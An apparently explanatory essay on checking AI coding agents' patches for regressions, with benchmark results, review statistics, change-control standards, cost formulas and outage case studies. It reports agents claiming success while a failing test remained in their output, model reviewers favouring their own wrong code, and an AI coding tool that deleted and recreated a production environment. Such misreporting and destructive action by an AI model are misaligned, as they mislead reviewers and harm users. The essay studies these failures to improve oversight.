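Writing the tests without seeing any code doesn't solve this. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the request alone, then ran the suites on the developers' correct implementation. The correct implementation passed in only 30% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, so a reviewer who relied on these suites would reject a large share of correct patches. Between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations failed the same suites, but those figures come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

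The agent's closing message is a poor guide too. In a sample of 300 failed and 300 successful submissions from earlier runs, the agent ended with a passing test run and a claim of success in 61% of the failures and 50% of the successes. In at least 43 of the failures, a test that later failed in grading was reported as failing the last time it appeared in the agent's output. A reviewer who read the test log instead of the summary could have spotted those failures.

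*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a prompt to address the overlap between an agent's code and its tests. After submitting a patch, the agent reviews it as a hostile reviewer would, and must work out the correct result from the request before looking again at what the patch produces. It must also rerun the existing tests for every file it touched, but this could miss effects on code in other files. The agent in the shop touched the file that contains parse_amount, and the bank-file import may well be in a different one.

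Tests that somebody else wrote help more. Cuadron and Gupta ran the same requests with and without the developers' tests for earlier requests in the code base. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 completed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see those tests. Part of the gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed.

### A second model as reviewer

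For their review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models. Each had failed the new request's tests or broken an earlier one. They paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them. A reviewer could write and run tests, with a limit of 60 model calls, before accepting the code, rejecting it or abstaining.

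| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
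| GPT-6.1-sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one. Seven reviewers accepted nearly everything, and the three GPT models rejected about half of everything. A statistic called Youden's J shows how well a reviewer separates the two groups. When every review ends in a decision, it is

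J = share of wrong code rejected − share of correct code rejected.

J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that flips a coin. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest J, about 0.15 (0.230 − 0.078). GPT-6 Astra rejected more of the wrong code, 59.6%, but it also rejected almost as much of the correct code, so its J was only 0.01. Its figures imply that it gave the correct and wrong versions the same verdict in about 84% of pairs, which suggests that its verdicts depended more on the request than on the code.

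Suppose 86 of 1,000 patches are faulty, which matches the 8.6% of BOBA-BENCH requests that ended in a new failure. At the rates in the table, Opus 5.5 would reject 20 of the faulty patches and 71 of the sound ones. Of the patches it accepted, 7.3% would be faulty. GPT-6 Astra would reject more than half of the patches, and 8.4% of the ones it accepted would be faulty.

Several reviewers were also more lenient towards their own work, even though they didn't know it was theirs. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. This may be because a reviewer misreads the request in the same way as the author did. Different models can also share a misreading, so a second model is a less independent check than it appears. When two models both failed somewhere in the same chain, their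 first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the failures had been independent.

In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the code. Counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the poor results. Some of the "wrong" code may have been acceptable, since Cuadron and Gupta attribute about a sixth of failures in the main experiment to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. That would explain only a small part of the 77% to 95% that the lenient reviewers accepted. An agent had already failed to notice the mistakes in the wrong implementations, so obvious faults were probably rare, but the same is true of the patches that agents submit to real projects.

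The results cover only Python projects, many of them small. They also combine regressions with unfinished requests, so they don't show whether the reviewers were better at finding one than the other.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that agents can replace human inspection, partly because SWE-bench scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench measures how well a model writes patches, not how well it reviews them. The models in BOBA-BENCH complete about 95% of requests taken one at a time but judge finished code correctly only 53% of the time.

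### Reviewers with more to go on

Other work suggests that better training or evidence can make a model reviewer useful. *SWE-Review* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that explores the code base, then accepts the patch or requests changes and gives a structured diagnosis. The paper reports that this reviewer makes better decisions than one that sees a fixed selection of the code. Revising patches in response to the diagnoses improved results 3.7 times as much as generating fresh attempts. Training one model on both reviews and fixes let it review and revise its own patches, which improved results by 10.6 percentage points.

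Those gains are consistent with the BOBA-BENCH results, because a diagnosis can help an agent improve a patch even if the reviewer's decision to accept or reject it is often wrong. The gains are also measured in requests resolved, so they don't show how often the reviewer would catch a regression.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) varies what the reviewer sees. When shown only the patch, a small model (eight billion parameters) accepted all nine test-set patches that omitted part of the request. When given results from the official tests, a weak reviewer could tell defective patches from sound ones. The paper treats this result as an upper limit, because a real project may have no such tests for a new request.

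As a practical substitute, the reviewer in the paper receives the results of generated tests and a list of errors that the patch introduced, found without running the code. The method keeps a generated test only if it fails on the unpatched code. This filter works for detecting unfinished requests but is wrong for detecting regressions. For example, a test that expects the import to reject a row without an amount passes on the unpatched code, so the filter would discard it. Finding regressions requires keeping the tests that pass on the unpatched code.

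Reading can also catch incomplete patches that pass the tests. In *SecProbe* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna twice judged whether each of 353 patches fully repaired a security fault, using the test results and a reference fix, and an expert settled the disagreements. Of the 100 patches that passed the tests, the expert judged eight to be incomplete. There may have been more, because the expert saw only the disputed patches and couldn't correct a mistake made in both judgements. However, a reviewer of a new change usually has no reference fix to compare it with.

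Few benchmarks test how well a reviewer understands and analyses a change, which is the part of reviewing that matters most here. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 99 papers and found 14 data sets on this from before large language models, but only one since. They recommend new benchmarks that cover impact analysis and run the code.

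### What an outside verdict adds

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much it helps to tell an agent that its work is wrong. After each failed request except the last, the agent got one round of repair in a fresh conversation. It received the original request and a message that external verification had failed, but not why. On average, this raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models, and three of the ten gains could be due to chance.

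In a separate experiment, naming the failing tests in the message helped models repair more of their failed requests. GPT-5.6-sol repaired 30% after one bare message and 46% when the message also named the tests, while Kimi K3 improved from about 30% to 47%. Repeating the bare message took about three rounds to match this. Starting a fresh conversation without any message didn't help, so the improvement came from the information in the messages.

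The verdicts came from hidden tests, which a project doesn't have. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that a person can often supply the verdict by trying the feature. Trying the checkout would show if it still rejected a blank discount box, but the agent's edit to parse_amount makes the checkout work. The person would notice the fault in the import only after loading a bank file with a blank row.

Wrong verdicts also do harm. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta randomly told GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed. The agents changed the code in at least about 98% of these cases. Only 1.4% of GPT-5.6-sol's repair rounds and 1.7% of Astra's broke a hidden test, but these breakages accumulate over a chain. Among 100 chains, GPT-5.6-sol completed 44% without verdicts and 60% with perfect ones. It completed 58% when one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm, and 47% when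 half of them did. Every real failure was reported in this experiment, so a model reviewer that also accepts wrong code would help less.

### Why a repaired patch needs a fresh regression run

In BOBA-BENCH, the repair rounds raised the regression rate for all ten models, by 3 to 9 percentage points, although only four of the increases were clearly above zero. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the rise to the fresh conversation, in which the agent has to work out again how the code is supposed to work.

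Suppose a reviewer tells the shop's agent that the import now records a row without an amount as a payment of zero. The agent leaves parse_amount unchanged and makes the import reject every payment of zero.

| Bank-file row | Base version | First patch | Repaired patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amount | Row rejected | Payment of 0 recorded | Row rejected |
| "0.00" | Payment of 0 recorded | Payment of 0 recorded | Row rejected |
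| "120.00" | Payment of 120 recorded | Payment of 120 recorded | Payment of 120 recorded |

The repair fixes the reported fault but creates another, which a reviewer who reran only the blank-row test would miss. The first patch's clean results for other rows no longer count, because they came from different code. The repaired patch needs its own candidate impact set and its own regression run, which must compare it with the base version. Comparing it only with the first patch would show the blank row as a difference, even though the repair has restored the original behaviour.

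A small correction after review needs the same treatment. If a reviewer asks for a clearer variable name and the agent also tidies a neighbouring function, the earlier test results no longer apply to the patch the project is about to merge.

### How people review agents' changes

Many agents' pull requests have no record of a person examining them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 of them from popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had some human involvement.

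They then compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects.

| Recorded activity | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | Humans' pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Any review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Some human involvement | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human reviewers only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments that direct an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in review about equally often in both groups, so the low figure for agents across all the projects may be due more to the projects than to who wrote the code. The form of the review differed, however, in that about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix an error. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much independent checking took place.

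These records show review activity, not how many faults the reviewers found. Duma and colleagues would count a patch as unreviewed if a maintainer read it carefully and approved it without a comment, but they would count a comment that says only "looks good to me" as human review. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the pull requests.

In a survey of 239 software practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. But they reported largely similar kinds of checks for both, so their distrust may not lead them to look for different faults. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer attention or simply more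 problems to fix.

In a small experiment by Hanam and colleagues, people reading a plain diff missed most of the calls with wrong arguments in the longest file, but found all of them when a tool showed them the affected code. This suggests that a human reviewer needs the impact set as well as the patch.

### What a reader can judge

Reading works well for checking whether an edit goes beyond the request. For each edited function, the reviewer can ask which part of the request requires the change. This check would have exposed the colon that Claude Fable 5 restored in BOBA-BENCH, because the request concerned only lists and the colon was in the method for dictionaries.

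The same question would not have exposed the other traced fault, because every edit concerned a feature that the request named. GPT-5.6-sol redesigned three features so that they would work together, and two of them no longer worked when used alone. Five of the ten models broke the same two tests on that request, so a second model might well have missed the problem. A reviewer would have had to ask how people used the features before the change, then try them that way.

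The mismatch in the parse_amount change is visible before anyone runs the program, because the request concerns only the checkout but the edit is in a shared function. This gives the reviewer a reason to check the other callers, though it doesn't prove that anything is broken.

A reader can also judge whether a test's expected result makes sense, which running the test cannot show. Someone who works with the shop's bank files could see at once that a row without an amount should not create a payment.

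## When should the change be admitted, narrowed or refused?

A reviewer needs much less evidence to refuse a patch than to admit one. One input outside D on which the two versions differ is enough, unless whoever is responsible for that behaviour accepts the difference. Admitting a patch always carries some risk. Asking for a narrower patch makes sense when a smaller edit would fulfil the request and leave fewer behaviours to check.

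### What formal rules require before approval

US federal agencies must follow written rules for this decision, set out in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In revision 5, control CM-4 requires an agency to analyse a change for possible security and privacy impacts before making it. CM-3 requires the agency to review each controlled change, approve or disapprove it after explicitly considering those impacts, and record the decision. CM-4 applies even to systems where a failure would do little harm, while CM-3 applies only to systems of moderate or high impact. Further provisions require testing before the change is final and, for the most critical systems, analysis in a separate test environment.

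The organisation decides which kinds of change are controlled and who approves them. The required analysis covers only security and privacy. A reviewer could find no such impact in the edit to parse_amount and meet the requirement, even though the bank-file import records false payments. A stricter reviewer, however, might call those payments a loss of data integrity.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software (2006, amended in 2015), comes closer to requiring that unrelated behaviour be preserved. A manufacturer may change a controlled item only in response to an approved change request. It must work out whether the change could create a new cause of harm and, for software that could injure someone, whether it could interfere with an existing safeguard. The import's rejection of blank rows is a safeguard that a change elsewhere could break, since it relies on an error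 raised in another function. The manufacturer must also repeat any verification that the change has invalidated and, for changes made during system testing, run tests to show that they have no unintended side effects. But the standard requires only "appropriate" testing, and the manufacturer decides how much that is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices obtain approval for some changes in advance. In its guidance on predetermined change control plans, first issued in final form in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an impact assessment. In the assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each modification and examines how the modifications affect one another and what they do in combination. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria,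 and the FDA judges whether they are good enough. A later change that stays within the plan and meets the criteria needs no new submission.

None of these texts has separate rules for changes that an AI system writes, so the ordinary requirements apply. The FDA's guidance concerns AI inside the device, not an agent editing the device's code. IEC 62304's category for "software of unknown provenance" covers ready-made components and older code without adequate development records, so code that an agent writes for the device today doesn't obviously belong there. The FDA's approach of writing criteria before the patch exists is also useful outside medicine, because the criteria can't be adjusted to fit the patch.

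### How much checking is a change worth?

The formal rules don't give a point at which to stop checking. Comparing expected loss with cost does. Another check is worth running if

p × d × L > cost of the check,

where p is the chance that the patch still contains a regression, d is the share of such regressions that the check would catch, and L is the loss if one gets through. With a 2% chance, a check that catches half, and a loss of $50,000, the check is worth up to

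0.02 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $500.

The cost of a check includes the time people spend on false alarms. If a check flags one sound patch in five and each alarm takes $60 of an engineer's time to dismiss, false alarms add an average of $12 per sound patch. The cost of delay should also be included if somebody is waiting for the change.

Each clean result lowers the value of the next check. After one clean result from a check that catches half of all regressions, p drops from 2% to about 1%, so a second check of the same strength is worth about $250. If that is also clean, a third is worth about $127. These values hold only if each new check can find regressions the earlier ones missed. Rerunning the shop's test suite would add almost nothing, because no test uses blank text.

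A weak check can therefore be worth running, even if nobody should rely on it alone. The best model reviewer in BOBA-BENCH caught 23% of the wrong code. At the same p and L, that catch rate would be worth $230, far more than the cost of a few minutes of computing and an occasional false alarm. The 23% also counts code that left requests unfinished, so it is only a rough guide to regressions.

The rule's weak point is its inputs. The per-request rates for agents run from about 2% to 12%, and at 12% the check above is worth $3,000 instead of $500. A reviewer can often decide without knowing the exact rate, since a $50 check is worth running at any rate in that range, while a $5,000 check is too expensive even at 12%. The rule also treats L as an average, which is a mistake if the worst case would put the company out of business. Once a check has found a regression, p is 1, so the reviewer no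 longer needs the formula and has to decide what to do about the fault.

### Sending riskier changes to deeper checks

The value of p differs from patch to patch. A risk score estimates it from features such as the number of lines and files edited, the past faults in those files and the number of other parts that depend on them. A team can train the score on records of which earlier changes led to incidents, and send the highest-scoring changes to slower checks. Meta used a predictor like this to choose changes for its just-in-time tests.

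Suppose 20 of 1,000 patches contain a regression, and the score puts 100 patches in a high-risk group that includes ten of the 20.

| Group | Patches | With a regression | p | Value of a check that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 10 | 10% | $2,500 |
| Other | 900 | 10 | 1.1% | $278 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | $500 |

A $1,000 check is too expensive to run on every patch, but it pays for itself in the high-risk group. The score is useful here even though it misses half of the faulty patches and nine out of ten patches it flags are sound. The other 900 patches still need the cheaper checks.

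A score trained on people's changes may not suit agents' changes. Ferdous and colleagues found that agents did worse than people at upkeep, so a score that treats upkeep as safe would underestimate the risk of agents' upkeep changes. Most scores also carry little information about L. The agent's edit to parse_amount would probably get a low score because it is tiny, although it alters how the shop records money. Fixed rules can cover this gap, for example by requiring a comparison of the old and new versions for any edit to a shared function that handles payments.

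### Changes that cannot be undone

The harm from a faulty change depends heavily on whether somebody can reverse it. If a patch misplaces a button, restoring the old code fixes the problem. But a data migration, which converts stored data to a new form, can destroy information that the old code needs.

Suppose the shop has an old table that stores amounts as text, and a migration converts them to numbers and replaces every blank with 0. Nobody can then tell which zeros used to be blank, and reinstalling the previous program doesn't restore that information. A backup helps only partly, because restoring Tuesday's copy on Thursday discards two days of orders. If the possible loss is $2 million instead of $50,000, the check that was worth $500 is worth $20,000.

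That justifies a rehearsal on a full copy of the data, with a comparison of row counts, totals and blanks before and after. It also helps to split the migration into steps that someone can reverse:

1. Add the new column and leave the old one in place.
2. Have the program write to both columns, and compare them for a few weeks.
3. Switch the program to reading the new column.
4. Delete the old column in a separate change, once nothing reads it.

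Only the last step is irreversible, and by then the shop has weeks of evidence.

Agents can also take destructive actions without proposing a patch. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that in December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let an AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a cost calculator for customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon called this an "extremely limited event" that affected one service in parts of mainland China. Reviewing patches doesn't prevent actions like this, so limits are needed on what the agent has permission to delete.

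The edit to parse_amount is partly irreversible too. Reverting the code would stop new false payments, but those already in the payments table would stay there until somebody found them.

### A verdict covers one base version

Two patches that each pass every check can still fail when combined. In the shop, the refund form discards blank entries before it calls parse_amount. One developer removes the form's own check because parse_amount raises an error on blank text, and the form can discard the entry when that happens. Another developer makes parse_amount return 0 for blank text and adds a check to the import so that it still rejects blank rows. With both patches merged, the form treats blank entries as 0 instead of discarding them.

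| Version | Blank entry in the refund form |
|---|---|
| Base version | Discarded |
| With the tidied form only | Discarded |
| With the new parse_amount only | Discarded |
| With both patches | Refund claim for 0 |

The two patches edit different files, so the merge tool reports no conflict. Both reviewers were right about the version they tested, but once either patch is merged, the other reviewer's verdict no longer applies to the current version.

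A merge queue tests each patch on the version of the program it will join. The queue takes the current program, adds the patches ahead in line and then the new patch, and runs the required tests on the combination. If the tests pass, the queue merges the patch; otherwise it removes the patch and retests those behind it. GitHub offers this as a merge queue, and GitLab as merge trains.

A queue that tests one patch at a time with a 28-minute suite can admit at most 51 patches a day, which several busy agents might exceed. Queues therefore test patches in parallel or in batches. If each patch has a 2.5% chance of failing, a batch of five passes 88% of the time, and the queue has to split only the failed batches to find the faulty patch.

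The queue catches only conflicts that a test covers. Without a test of a blank refund entry, it would merge both patches above. If other changes have been merged since the review, the reviewer should therefore check whether any of them touched the patch's candidate impact set, and repeat the comparisons those changes could have affected.

### Releasing in stages

After a patch is merged, a team can still limit any damage by releasing it in stages. The new version might go to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. At each stage, the team compares errors, speed and other measurements with those from the old version, and rolls back to the old version if the new one does worse. Some teams also put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that lets them turn the code off without a new release.

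Staged release exposes the patch to conditions that are hard to reproduce beforehand, such as full traffic, real responses from outside services, and customers who rely on behaviour that no developer knew about. It also reduces L, because a fault that reaches 1% of users for a day usually does much less harm than one that reaches all of them for a month.

A small rollout stage can still miss rare faults, as can a sample of replayed traffic. If the patched import processes 5% of the shop's 50,000 bank rows in a month, and one row in 10,000 has no amount, the chance that it receives at least one such row is about 22%, assuming these rows occur independently.

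Even then, somebody has to notice the fault, and the usual monitoring would miss it because the patched import doesn't crash or report an error when it records a payment of zero. The impact analysis can be used to choose what to watch, which here is the numbers of zero payments and rejected rows. The stages may also not be properly separate. Both versions write to the same payments table, so a false payment from the 5% would appear in the nightly report for the whole shop.

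### A fix that ran for three months before it failed

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and many other Microsoft 365 services failed for almost a full day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect that was specific to the configuration of Exchange Online's gateway servers and absent from standard Windows. Microsoft said the incident had nothing to do with AI agents or a cyberattack, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). The case is relevant because the change had passed both testing and a staged release.

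The defect came from a fix Microsoft had prepared for these servers in July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, saying that the fix spread worldwide over several weeks without any problem and then ran for more than three months. Under heavy load, it caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for something only one can use at a time. Microsoft's load tests had tended to use weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the contention is worse on newer machines with more cores.

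The fault appeared when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft states that this combination is within normal limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*), but in its final report it attributed it to planned maintenance.

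IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that nearly 14% of capacity was missing. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the others and overloaded them in turn, until more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

Rollback didn't help much either. In a statement quoted by Constantin, Lamanna wrote that the usual tools, including feature flags, could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), each server then needed five steps, including two restarts, and the update reached the first part of the capacity at 07:20 UTC on 13 November. The outage had started 15 hours earlier, at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, according to 365Fanatic's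 *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

A staged release is therefore evidence only about the conditions that occurred during the stages. Three months of normal service did not test this combination of load and capacity. In hindsight, it would have been useful for an impact record to list heavy load on machines with many cores as untested. A team can also create the rare conditions on purpose, for example by moving extra traffic to a few updated servers while engineers watch. Easy rollback may not last, so a team that relies on it should find out how long it will keep working.

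Releasing fixes faster helps with some of this but leaves less time to observe them. In a memo quoted by The Korea Times, Microsoft's Jason Henderson complained that an urgent fix in a separate incident had taken five to six days to deploy worldwide. He wants the most urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. That may well be right when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. But an hour of staged release would miss any fault that appears only at the daily peak, so such a fix depends more on checks before release.

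### Should an agent's change need a senior signature?

An organisation can also base the amount of checking on who wrote the change. Amazon reportedly introduced such a rule in March 2026, after a series of failures in its online shop. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (wide damage from each failure) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the same note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

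Amazon disputes this account. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports the company's reply that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior signature. Amazon said in a public rebuttal that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's more detailed explanation that an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Fortune also cites the Financial Times's finding that somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting.

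The two sides disagree about whether the rule exists, and the published evidence doesn't settle it. They disagree less about the wiki incident, since an engineer can act on an agent's mistake without using any code the agent wrote. A rule limited to AI-written code would miss that case, while one covering all AI-assisted changes might include it, but only if engineers reported all the advice they took from an agent.

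Requiring a senior engineer's signature is simple and makes a named person responsible, but an engineer who receives only the patch still doesn't see the callers it affects. It makes more sense to spend senior engineers' time on changes with a high p × L, whoever wrote them, and to give the engineers the impact set and the before-and-after results. Authorship can still count as one input to p. By Amazon's account, reducing L would have helped too, because its systems let one person's error do more damage than it should have.

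### The impact record for parse_amount

For the shop, the evidence fits on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Treat a blank discount box at checkout as a discount of zero |
| Patch | parse_amount returns 0 for blank text instead of raising an error |
| Base version | Release 4.1, run alongside the patched version in an identical environment |
| Intended change (D) | Checkouts with a blank discount box |
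| Must stay the same | Everything else, including the rejection of bank-file rows without an amount |
| Could be affected | Checkout, bank-file import, refund form, nightly report, outside accounting service |
| Existing tests | All pass on both versions, but none uses blank text |
| Blank discount box | Error before, order completed with a discount of 0 after. **Wanted** |
| Bank row without an amount | Row rejected before, payment of 0 recorded after. **Regression** |
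| Nightly report after that file | Row not counted before, counted as a payment after. **Regression** |
| Blank refund entry | Discarded by both versions. **Preserved** |
| Not checked | The accounting service's response to a payment of 0; simultaneous checkouts; speed on large bank files |
| If released and reversed | False payments would remain in the database and possibly in the accounting service |
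| **Decision** | **Refused. Narrower patch requested** |
| Edit to make instead | Leave parse_amount as it is in release 4.1. In the checkout code, treat a blank box as zero before calling it |
| Tests to add | Blank discount box gives a discount of 0; bank row without an amount is rejected |
| Needed before admission | A new record for the new patch, and a full test run on the version it will join |
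| Question for the developer | Does the bank ever use a blank amount to mean something, such as a cancelled payment? |

The checkout fix doesn't have to wait for the open question about cancelled payments to be settled, because the narrower patch doesn't change the import. If the shop later wants a record of cancelled payments, the developer can request that as a separate change with its own D.

When the agent submits the narrower patch, the reviewer runs the same inputs again and finds a difference only at the checkout. The unchecked items for the import and the accounting service no longer matter, because the patch doesn't touch any code they use. Simultaneous checkouts remain unchecked, but the reviewer has no particular reason to suspect that the edit causes a problem there. The shop can reverse the edit in minutes, though it would have to correct any wrongly priced orders by hand. If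 the full test run passes on the version the patch will be merged into, the reviewer can admit the patch.
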